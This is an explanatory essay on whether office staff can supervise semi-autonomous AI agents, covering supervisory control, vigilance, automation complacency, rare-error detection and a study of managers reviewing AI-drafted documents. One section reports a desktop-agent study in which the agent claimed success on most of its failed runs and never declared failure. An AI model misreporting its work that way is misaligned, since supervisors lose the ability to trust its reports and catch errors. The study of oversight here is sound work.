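# Can ordinary office workers supervise semi-autonomous software agents?

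## What supervising a software agent involves

A software agent is a program built on an AI model that takes a goal, plans the steps towards it and acts in other programs with only occasional human input. Offices use agents for email, purchasing, document drafting and web research. An agent's supervisor is the person who sets its task, checks its work and can stop or correct it, whatever their job title. Most supervisors are staff with no training in software or in monitoring machines. Engineers and psychologists were asking whether, and under what conditions, such people catch the errors of other machines decades before office agents existed.

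An accounts clerk at a medium-sized firm might supervise an agent that opens emailed invoices, matches each one to a purchase order and a delivery note, and drafts a payment. The clerk reviews the drafts and releases them. Most are right, but occasionally the agent drafts a payment even though the supplier has sent the same invoice twice under two numbers, half the goods never came, or the bank details differ from those on file. The clerk used to come across such problems while matching the documents, but now has to find them in a finished draft without having done the matching.

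### Supervisory control

Supervising a software agent is a form of what the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan named supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors a machine that does the task itself. Sheridan developed the idea in the 1970s for robots on the seabed, where divers were at risk and robots could not yet work unsupervised. He usually listed five tasks for the supervisor: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984), he added a sixth task between monitoring and intervening, which was discovering that the machine had failed or finished.

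The clerk does all of these. Planning means deciding which suppliers and what amounts the agent may handle. Teaching, which for Sheridan means giving the machine its commands, covers the written instructions and any standing rules, which set permissions in advance (allow, ask or never) for a whole kind of action. The clerk monitors by reading drafts and sometimes the action record, the agent's log of its steps and reasons. Intervening may mean rejecting a draft, redoing the match by hand or rewriting the instructions. The clerk learns by, for example, noticing that credit notes keep going wrong and starting to check them first. Redoing the match by hand requires the clerk to have kept that skill, and Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" argued that automation erodes it. A clerk with several agents also has to divide attention among them. Engineers use the term "fan-out"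 for the number of agents that one person can keep working without neglecting any.

Supervising a software agent is similar to supervising Sheridan's robots, but not identical. In one early system at his laboratory, the operator recorded commands for a robot arm to grip a nut, turn it half a circle and pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm turned it again. The operator could stop everything with a button or take over by pulling on the control stick. The operator had chosen every step, including the test for whether the job was done, whereas the clerk has chosen almost none. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe this as the difference between delegating action and delegating discretion. A user who gives an agent a goal also hands over the judgment about how to reach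 it, and the agent may revise its plan halfway through. The supervisor therefore has more to check than the robot operator did, because both the result and the way the agent reached it must be acceptable.

In a chapter on robots for space, Sheridan compared the arrangement to a human supervisor working with a human subordinate. The supervisor gives goals, constraints and orders, and the subordinate reports accomplishments, difficulties and concerns, providing raw data on request. These reports matter a great deal, because a supervisor who had to look at all the raw data might as well do the job.

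### Levels of automation

Machines differ in how much they do before a person has a say. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a ten-level scale, which *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance* (Wickens, Hollands and colleagues, 2015) summarises as running from fully manual work to full automation. Office agents belong in the upper middle. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it announces the action in time for the person to stop it. At level 7 it acts and then reports, and at level 8 it reports only if the person asks.

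The clerk's agent can operate at all four levels in one afternoon. A payment is at level 5 if it waits for the clerk to answer an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or deny the action. A payment that goes out at five o'clock unless the clerk objects is at level 6. Answering suppliers' routine emails is at level 7 if the agent sends the clerk a summary, and at level 8 if it only records them in a log that the clerk must open. OpenAI's description of the agent mode in ChatGPT, which Passi and Singh quote, also mixes levels. The agent asks permission before "actions of consequence", and at other times the user can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task. How much the supervisor sees beforehand therefore depends on which actions count as consequential. A single standing rule can move a whole class of actions from level 5 to level 7.

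A level on the scale describes what a person is entitled to do, which is a poor guide to what they actually do. A clerk who clicks "allow" on every prompt without reading it is formally at level 5 but has the influence of someone at level 8.

### How often agents fail, and whether they report it

Supervision matters because agents still often fail. The broadest measure of agents on paid work is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's work on the same brief, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's is at least as good. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's November announcement of two new models, reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6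 Astra. The best of the three fell short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten. Scores have risen very quickly, though. The best was 2.5% when the benchmark came out, and 15.8% when the Center for AI Safety published *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* earlier in 2026.

The projects behind the 59% figure are mostly design, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web applications, with little clerical work, and a product can lose to a professional's by being dull, so the figure is not the error rate of an invoice agent. One case from the Center for AI Safety does apply to office work. A client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have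 accepted it. The Center's automated judge, an agent that graded other agents' work, overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, and the Center went back to human evaluators for absolute scores.

Desktop tasks are closer to what a clerk's agent does. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on the Chinese model qwen3.7-plus through 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in ordinary programs such as a web browser and a spreadsheet. The agent's mean score was 82.9, against a human reference of 72.4, but it failed to complete 71 tasks fully. In 64 of those runs, the agent reported success in its last message, and in 61 of the 64 it mentioned no obstacle there. Of the other seven runs, six hit the step limit and a content filter stopped one. The agent could explicitly declare failure but never did so in roughly 9,100 calls to the model.

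For a supervisor, the useful figure is the share of claimed successes that were real, which was 267 of 331 runs, or 80.7%. A supervisor who accepted every "done" would have been wrong about one time in five. These are silent errors, which come with no warning and look like finished, correct work. In Sheridan's scheme, the agent reports both accomplishments and difficulties, but in the runs with false claims of success it left out the difficulties, which the supervisor most needed to know about.

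The agent's working notes often showed that it was having difficulty. In one failed run, the agent wrote that it had "been going in circles", then reported the task as done. Kumar and colleagues searched the notes for similar phrases and found them in 83% of failed runs, but also in 45% of successful ones, so a clerk who stopped the agent at every such phrase would interrupt many runs that would have succeeded. They found no sign of strategic deception. The test covers one main agent, and stronger models may report their failures better. However, a much weaker open model showed the same pattern, and fewer than half of its claims of completion were correct.

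### Two kinds of knowledge

To notice when an agent wrongly reports a task as done, a clerk has to know the work, such as what a delivery note proves, which supplier always ships in two batches, and why a round sum on a freight bill is odd. The clerk also has to know how agents fail. For instance, an agent may fill a gap with a plausible purchase-order number, or report completing a step it skipped. Experienced office staff often know the work well, but few have had occasion to learn how agents fail, and seeing a long run of correct drafts does not teach them.

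Passi and Singh spent time in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on its own routine tasks, and two of their cases illustrate the two kinds of knowledge. In the first, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct procedure averages each fly separately and then averages across flies. The agent used a single fly to represent the group, and because that fly happened to be typical, the final numbers fell within tolerance and the run passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". He could tell because he knew how the laboratory computes such an average and had looked at the procedure as well as the output. This is knowledge of the work, and clerks have the equivalent for their own work.

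The second case involved labels attached to single frames of video. One programming language counts from zero and another from one, and an agent that moves data between them without allowing for this shifts every label by a frame. The program runs without an error message and the graph still looks plausible. Knowing about flies does not help much in catching this mistake. A supervisor has to know that software goes wrong in this way to think of checking for it.

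Sheridan expressed the danger mathematically. He measured a person's knowledge by how far it narrows down the possible states of the world. With four equally likely states, someone who is certain of one has the maximum, log₂ 4 = 2 bits. This measure ignores whether the person is right, so he used a second one, calibration, or more exactly miscalibration. It is the sum over all states of q × log(q/p), where p is the probability the person gives to a state and q is the true probability. Suppose a draft payment can be correct, wrong in amount, wrong in payee or a duplicate, and the clerk is sure that every draft is correct. The clerk has the full 2 bits of knowledge. But if each kind of error occurs in even 1% of drafts, the miscalibration is infinite, since p is zero where q is not. Sheridan remarked that this is as it should be, because no evidence can revise a probability that starts at zero.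 A clerk who gave each error one chance in a thousand would be miscalibrated by only 0.06 bits and could still learn from a bad draft.

Knowledge is also the first of four components that Passi and Singh require for effective oversight. It means an adequate understanding of what the system can do and where it fails. Observation means seeing and being able to interpret what the agent does, including intermediate steps. Control means being able to limit the agent's tools and data, require confirmation or forbid a course of action. Intervention means being able to pause or redirect the agent, undo its actions or shut it down in time. They argue that intervention depends on the other three, but that builders have concentrated on it because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. For example, the clerk's working "reject" button doesn't help when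 the clerk cannot see what is wrong with a draft.

This framework comes from fieldwork among scientists who test agents for a living. It does not measure how many more errors people catch when all four components are in place. It matters to the argument because it identifies what an experiment should vary and includes a warning that supervisors who have formal responsibility without the means to exercise it will take the blame for failures that the builder or employer helped cause.

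### Measuring whether supervision works

Three measures describe how well a supervisor performs. The detection rate is the share of real errors that the supervisor notices. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct actions or outputs that the supervisor wrongly rejects. Timeliness is how soon the supervisor notices an error, such as whether they notice a wrong payment before or after the bank sends it. Any of these measures is misleading on its own. For example, a clerk who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%, but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

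An example with invented numbers shows how the agent's error rate interacts with the clerk's accuracy. The agent takes 200 actions a day and gets 3% of them wrong, so 6 are errors and 194 are correct. If the clerk detects 45% of the errors and wrongly stops 5% of the correct actions, then on an average day the clerk catches 2.7 errors, misses 3.3, and stops 9.7 correct actions. The table varies these assumptions, and all its figures are also invented.

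| Case, per 200 actions | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors uncaught | Good actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3% wrong, 45% detection, 5% false alarms | 6 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| Better agent: 1% wrong, same clerk | 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Stricter clerk: 90% detection, 20% false alarms | 6 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 38.8 |

In the basic case, about one in five of the clerk's objections (2.7 of 12.4) catches a real error. With the better agent it is one in twelve, although the clerk has not changed, so a manager who counts only objections might conclude that the checking is a waste of time. If the clerk notices a third of the caught errors only after the payment run, the review prevents 1.8 errors a day instead of 2.7. The clerk would need to detect almost 97% of errors to miss only one in a five-day week.

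The invented rates are plausible. Kumar and colleagues built an automatic alarm for their desktop agent that watches for signs such as repeated actions and unusual screens. It caught 42.3% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. It fired a median of 31 steps before the run ended, so there was usually time to act.

The pair should be compared with the agent working unchecked and with the clerk doing everything by hand. If the clerk alone would get 4 of the 200 wrong, the pair lets out the fewest wrong payments, 3.3 against 4 for the clerk and 6 for the agent. But the pair also makes the fewest right decisions, 187 against 194 for the agent and 196 for the clerk, because it holds up 9.7 good payments. Leaving aside the clerk's time, adding the review to the agent is worthwhile if an error that gets through does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a good action wrongly stopped. That is very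 likely for payments, since a held payment needs a second look, while a payment to a fraudster may be gone for good. It is probably not the case for sorting newsletters.

Many studies of people working with AI mainly compare the pair with the person alone. A stricter test compares the pair with whichever of the two does better alone, which requires measuring the AI by itself as well. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's office agents existed. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46). When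 the AI was better, adding the person lowered performance below that of the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of those experiments show the split. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. That is encouraging for clerks who know the work, but less so in the long run, as agents overtake people at one task after another.

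The result does not transfer directly to agents. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI offered advice and a person made the final decision, usually with the same information as the AI. A clerk supervising an agent can get more information, for example by phoning the warehouse. The pooled measures also include plain accuracy, which counts a held payment and a lost one as equal errors. Newer evidence does indicate that the finding is not limited to older AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered only generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 comparisons that had also tested the AI alone. Results were better where the person and the AI did separate parts of the task, though this came from an exploratory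 analysis. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the study, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

The poor results may partly reflect how researchers set up the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether they had been right. Studies that gave such feedback showed somewhat better joint results. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got feedback and with losses when they did not. These comparisons are between studies, so other differences may explain the results. They are still relevant to the clerk, who is more likely to hear about some mistakes than others. A supplier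 will call within days if the clerk wrongly holds a payment, but may never mention being paid twice.

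## Watching for rare faults: the clock test and later monitoring experiments

In the worked example, the clerk caught 45% of the agent's errors regardless of the hour or how good the agent was, but real detection rates are less stable. Psychologists have studied them since the Second World War, mostly in people watching dials, radar screens and X-ray images, and much of what they found is relevant to a clerk checking a pile of draft payments.

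### The clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrew on patrol over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips as a flight went on. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

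Mackworth replaced the radar with a simpler display. A pointer moved around a plain white face in regular steps, like the second hand of a clock, and occasionally took a double step. For two hours, the watcher's only task was to press a button at each double step. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, there were about 12 double steps in each half-hour. At one step a second, that is one in every 150 steps.

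In the results Mackworth published in 1948, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly until the end of the watch. Psychologists now call this decline in detecting rare signals during continuous watching the vigilance decrement. Later researchers found it in many other tasks. The decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

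The decrement can be smaller than the share of signals people miss from the start. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, watchers detected about 85% of signals at first and about 75% later. In another, detection fell from about 67% to just above 50% over two hours, so watchers were missing about a third of the signals before they had time to tire. These curves are averages, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) points out that individuals seldom follow them closely, so an employer could not use one to work out when a particular clerk needs a break.

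Mackworth also tested remedies for the decrement. A telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break, or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove it. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. An employer who only tells staff to check an agent's work carefully is relying on something close to this last remedy.

### Why detection falls

There are two main explanations. On the depletion account, watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up attention faster than the person can restore it. On the underload account, the work is so dull that the person's mind wanders. Depletion would be a reason to make the watch shorter and easier, while underload would be a reason to give the watcher more to do.

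Psychologists long thought vigilance tasks were undemanding and blamed the vigilance decrement on too little stimulation. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argues against that view, using studies of workload, brain activity and stress. People were less engaged and more distressed after these tasks than before, with larger changes after harder tasks. The decrement also tends to be steeper on harder tasks, and lack of sleep makes it worse. Helton and Russell (2015) add that these tasks draw on specific executive processes rather than willpower in general.

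There is also good evidence for the underload account. In studies that Hemmerich and colleagues review, people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, reported more stray thoughts as time passed, and improved when the task became more varied or engaging. Mackworth's telephone call also fits this account better, since answering the telephone is not obviously restful.

Some researchers have tried to combine the two. In one experiment, detection declined under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, although later work has not always reproduced this. Another proposal, the resource-control account, holds that the supply of attention stays constant and the mind wanders by default, but the executive control that keeps attention on the task weakens over time. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) offers some support, though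 the correlation between the two declines was fairly small. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover all the findings, and on this evidence they are probably right.

A watcher who misses a fault may have noticed nothing, or may have noticed something and decided not to report it. Signal detection theory separates these two cases. Suppose that every draft payment arouses some suspicion in the clerk, more on average for wrong drafts than for correct ones, but with considerable overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the clerk objects. Raising the criterion reduces both detections and false alarms, whereas a loss of sensitivity reduces detections without the same reduction in false alarms.

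Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity or the criterion changes during a watch. John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded in 1977 that watchers consistently adopt a stricter criterion as time passes, and that this often accounts for the whole decrement. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many of those tasks were so easy that people made almost no false alarms even at the start. A stricter criterion then cannot lower the false-alarm rate any further, so the change wrongly appears in the calculation as lost sensitivity.

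They tested this by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in occasional names of animals without four legs, which made false alarms more likely. When they compared only responses to the targets and these near misses, the criterion still became stricter, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. More recent analyses add a third possibility, that people lapse and stop responding to the display altogether for a time. The stricter criterion and the lapses have held up better than the loss of sensitivity, although Klein and Feltmate think it is too early to rule out that loss for every task.

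People may adopt a stricter criterion for reasons other than fatigue. The psychologist A. Craig argued in 1978, from 30 published studies, that people begin a watch expecting more signals than there are and then lower their rate of reports towards the true rate of signals. A clerk new to an agent might do the same, querying many drafts in the first week and few by the fourth.

### Complacency about a steady machine

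Mackworth's volunteers looked for the signals themselves, whereas a supervisor has to notice when a machine that does most of the work fails. Checking a machine less when it has usually been right is called automation complacency. The classic demonstration is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reports two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe the first of these experiments in more detail.

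In that experiment, 24 adults did three jobs at once after ten minutes' practice. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady, and supervised a program that watched four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten minutes. When the program caught one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the gauge. When it missed one (a silent error, in the terms used for agents), the green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the drifting pointer and press a key.

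The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated. They also said that the program was not completely reliable and that participants must catch whatever it missed. A clerk receives much the same instructions when an agent takes over the invoices.

The program's reliability differed between groups. For some people it stayed the same throughout, and for others it switched every ten minutes.

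| Program's reliability | Faults left to the person, per ten minutes | Person's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 87.5% | 2 of 16 | Stayed low |
| Constant at 56.25% | 7 of 16 | Stayed low, with no significant difference from the row above |
| Alternating between the two | 2 or 7 of 16 | Above 80% after the first 40 minutes |

The gap between the constant and alternating groups was clear within about 20 minutes and grew over the four half-hour sessions. The groups did equally well with the joystick and the fuel, so the alternating group did not detect faults better by neglecting the other work. It was no slower, either. In the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the program off, leaving every fault to the person. The constant groups then improved, but still did not reach the level of the alternating group.

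The program in the middle row missed almost half of all faults, yet people checked it no better than the program that missed one in eight. Within this range, how well people checked depended on the program's steadiness rather than its quality. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that steadiness would matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. A person forms a view of a device on first using it, and each similar encounter confirms that view. A program that performs identically in every block gives people no reason to reconsider, but one that suddenly misses seven faults where it had missed two gives them one.

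Complacency also depended on competition for attention. In the second experiment, watching the gauges was the only task, and people detected the program's failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability was constant. This kind of complacency therefore looks more like a decision than blind trust. People may be choosing, perhaps unconsciously, where to look when there is too much to watch, and on any given occasion their choice may even be sensible.

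It can nevertheless cancel much of the benefit of a better machine. The alternating program left an average of 4.5 faults per ten minutes to the person, who caught 80% of them and let 0.9 through. The steady program, at 87.5% detection, left only two, but its supervisor had to catch at least 55% of those to do as well, and detection in the steady groups stayed low. Across the steady groups, the person and program combined did worse than in the alternating group. The result shows why an agent's own accuracy is a poor guide to how many errors get past both agent and supervisor, though it is not a reason to make an agent erratic on purpose.

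In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also examined automation bias, a related tendency in which people using an imperfect decision aid overlook what it fails to flag or act on its wrong advice. They concluded that this bias occurs in teams as well as individuals and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. In an office, a second reviewer who sees the same confidently worded draft may therefore not be much of a safeguard. Their claim about training is a strong one, though, and practice with deliberately faulty automation differs from simple practice.

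### Rare errors

A good agent is steady and also makes few errors, and people miss a larger share of things that are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to it in 2005 with a laboratory search task, and their result raised concern about airport screening and radiology, where the targets are also rare. Jeremy Wolfe later described the effect in Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware*.

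Professionals also miss more faults when faults are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had expert readers of mammograms look at the same cancers both in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and in a test set where cancers were common. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that the readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test set. Because the cancers were the same, the difference cannot be because some were harder to see. But a clinic differs from a test session in other ways, so rarity may not explain all of it.

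Each kind of error can also be rare even when errors as a whole are fairly common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These were different items, so players may have missed the rarest ones partly because they hardly knew what they looked like. The same would apply to a clerk looking for rare errors.

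Some of the effect follows from ordinary statistics. Suppose the clerk's suspicion averages 0 for correct drafts and 2 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1, so that d′ is 2. Let p be the share of drafts that are wrong, and k the cost of passing a wrong draft relative to the cost of stopping a correct one. The clerk does least harm overall by objecting whenever suspicion exceeds

d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/(p × k)].

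If half the drafts are wrong, and passing a wrong draft is as bad as stopping a correct one, the best threshold is 1. The clerk then catches 84% of the wrong drafts and stops 16% of the correct ones. If only one draft in 100 is wrong, the best threshold rises to 3.3, and the clerk catches fewer than 10% of the wrong drafts and stops about one correct draft in 2,000, despite being just as good at telling them apart. If wrong drafts are still that rare but passing one is 50 times as bad as stopping a correct one, the best threshold drops to about 1.3, and the clerk catches 74% of the wrong drafts and stops 9% of the correct ones.

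People do seem to move their threshold in this direction. Common targets produce many more false alarms than rare ones, which is what a lower threshold would cause. Searchers may also miss rare targets because they give up too early when they expect to find nothing, or press the wrong key out of habit. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) tested such explanations with eye tracking and pictures shown in rapid sequence, and attributed misses to perception itself. A shifted threshold and poorer perception probably both contribute.

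If a clerk misses errors because their threshold for flagging them is too high, knowing the true cost of each mistake should help, although suppliers' complaints about held payments push the threshold higher. If the clerk does not perceive the error at all, adjusting the threshold will not help, so the draft has to show the discrepancy more clearly. Managers can also make errors less rare by planting some, called seeded errors.

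### From gauges to drafts

Of these effects, the vigilance decrement applies least well to office work. Mackworth's double step lasted only a moment, so anyone who looked away missed it, whereas a draft payment with the wrong bank details stays wrong until someone deals with it. According to Klein and Feltmate, Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over a watch when the signals remain in view. Clerks can also work at their own pace and get plenty of telephone calls, both of which help in vigilance tasks. The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further and argues that the decrement is largely a product of laboratories imposing dull watches on people. Hemmerich and colleagues disagree, citing similar declines in automated driving and military surveillance, but those jobs require continuous watching.

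Mammography is a closer comparison, because the reader works through finished images that stay on the screen. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of such readers that found no loss of sensitivity over time. But expert readers missed more than twice the share of cancers when cancers were rare. A clerk who reviews a batch of drafts is also likely to detect rare errors poorly from the start, but to do little worse in the second half-hour than in the first.

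When a supervisor instead watches an agent live, ready to press "stop", a wrong entry on a supplier's website may be visible for only a second or two before the next page loads. The supervisor is then in much the same position as the watcher at the clock, and should expect to miss more errors as time goes on.

The findings on complacency apply more directly to office work, whether the clerk watches the agent live or reviews its work later. The agent performs steadily, its errors come without warning, and the clerk has other work that someone is waiting for. A participant in the gauge experiment who looked away for ten seconds lost the chance to respond, but the clerk can usually return to a draft, so complacency would show up as shallow checking, such as reading the total without opening the delivery note. The single-task result gives some reason to think a protected half-hour for review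 would work better than glancing at drafts between other jobs, though checking an invoice takes longer than reading a gauge.

The rarity of errors will matter more as agents improve, but it does not cancel the benefit of a better agent. In the earlier example, a clerk who caught none of the better agent's errors would still let fewer through than a clerk who caught 45% of the worse agent's errors. The greater danger is errors that are both very rare and very expensive. A clerk who finds a wrong quantity every week may keep checking quantities but stop checking for changed bank details, which turn up once in two years.

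## Managers checking documents said to come from an AI

People in the gauge experiments supervised an unfamiliar program after ten minutes' practice. Managers who check budgets as part of their job might do better with a budget. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 experiment in which four researchers gave such managers documents from their own field, with errors built in, and varied only the description of who had drafted them. Emma Wiles works at Boston University, and the other three researchers work at the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of the consultancy Boston Consulting Group. Wiles had heard two human resources (HR) executives at a conference recommend treating AI agents like real employees, according to The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026).

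The detailed figures come from a preliminary draft of March 2026. The researchers published a revised version on July 1, and its two main percentages match those in the draft, according to Dunham (2026) in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

### The experiment

Wiles and colleagues first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in private-sector HR and finance, all of whom reviewed documents of the relevant kind at least once a quarter. About 60% had a graduate degree. Of all respondents, 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart or on a chart of who does what. The researchers' example of such an "AI employee" is close to the clerk's agent. It matches invoices to purchase orders and drafts approval memos, but a human manager must sign off each payment.

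About a week later, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review as many as they could of five documents, marking errors on screen. Finance managers got budgets and HR managers got job descriptions. Everyone in a field saw the same documents after one of three introductions:

- The manager had used an AI tool, which they had recently started using, to draft the documents.
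- ALEX-3, an AI employee, had drafted them. It had reported to the manager for six months and was on the department's organisation chart.
- Alex, a human employee, had drafted them. Alex had also reported to the manager for six months and was on the chart.

These introductions differ in more than the name of the author. In the first, the manager is checking their own work, done with a new tool. In the second, they are checking the work of a subordinate they have worked with for six months. Any difference between the two groups could come from either change.

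### Most errors missed under every label

Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference to how many errors they caught.

| Supposed author | Detection rate | Share of flags that marked a real error |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 41.1% | 70.5% |
| AI employee | 40.8% | 67.9% |
| Human employee | 40.8% | 70.3% |

The figures for the two employee labels are the tool group's average plus each label's estimated effect. Each effect on detection has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so a large average effect is unlikely but a small one is possible. The labels may also have been too weak to show their full effect. When the researchers asked afterwards who had drafted the documents, about a quarter of managers in the tool and human groups answered incorrectly, compared with about a tenth in the AI employee group.

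For anyone relying on human review, the detection rate matters more than the differences between labels. These managers knew the type of document and that their job was to review it, but they still missed about six errors in ten. Their 41% detection rate covers only the 713 who submitted a review. Counting the other 100 as having caught nothing would lower it to about 36%. The earlier worked example assumed that the clerk caught 45% of errors. At 41%, the clerk would miss 3.5 of the day's six errors instead of 3.3.

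Managers missed just as many errors when they thought a person had written the document, so trust in AI and automation complacency can't explain the low detection rate. It seems to reflect the ordinary difficulty of finding mistakes in a finished document that someone else wrote.

The managers also flagged things that were not errors, and these made up about three in ten of their flags. This figure differs from the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct items that were flagged. Anyone who corrected the documents from these reviews would have changed some things that were right.

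Managers in an office might catch a larger or smaller share of errors than those in this experiment. The experiment gave managers only twenty minutes to check five documents, and they could not phone a colleague to ask about an odd figure. But every document contained errors, whereas a good agent makes few, and the mammography studies suggest that people find a larger share of errors when errors are common. The 41% is therefore a poor guide to the share of errors a particular office would catch, but it is a good reason not to assume that people who know the work will check it reliably.

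The managers were not good at judging their own reviews either. The researchers asked whether they wanted someone else to review the documents as well. When asking carried no penalty, nearly all said yes. The researchers then changed the terms so that managers who asked for another reviewer gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Under these terms, 46% of the tool group asked for another reviewer. Only 58% of that group made the choice that matched their performance, which is not much better than chance.

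### Firms that list agents as staff

The result that made the news concerns the 23% of managers whose companies already put AI agents on an organization chart. Among them, the "AI employee" label was associated with worse checking. Their detection rate was 37% when they thought a tool had drafted the documents and about 30% when they thought the "AI employee", ALEX-3, had.

The researchers' headline figure, a drop of 7 points or 16%, is for a slightly different measure called F1, which fell from 0.44 to 0.37. F1 combines the detection rate (D) with the share of flags that were right (P), as 2DP/(D + P), so a manager scores well only by finding many errors without flagging much else. The detection rate itself also fell by about 7 points, but it started lower, so its relative drop was nearer 19%.

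When asked to divide 100 points of accountability for the documents, the same managers gave themselves 51 and the AI system 19 under the tool label, but gave themselves about 42 and the AI about 27 under the AI employee label. With tickets at stake, requests for another reviewer rose from 50% to 72%. The human employee label produced neither the drop in detection nor the rise in requests.

According to Wiles, a name and a job title change who seems responsible for a mistake. People who find an error in a spreadsheet think that they made it, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, she told Dunham, they might think that Steve did. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes a manager whose company has an agent called Kevin on how colleagues react to errors there: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Kevin cannot lose a bonus or a job, so the blame goes to something that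 bears no consequences, a gap that Wiles and colleagues call an accountability wedge.

Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, that the extra requests for review were "passing the buck". The experiment's scoring supports a kinder interpretation, because the share of managers in this subgroup whose choice about further review fitted their performance was about 68% under the AI employee label, compared with about 51% under the tool label. Managers who saw the AI employee label had caught fewer errors, so asking for help was more often the right decision. Requesting a second reader after skimming a budget takes up a colleague's time, but it does less damage than approving the budget.

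### How much weight the subgroup can carry

If 23% of the managers who submitted reviews came from such firms, the subgroup had about 165 people, or roughly 55 under each label. The effect of the AI employee label on detection was 8.6 points worse in these firms than in the others, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 points, so the difference could be trivial or serious.

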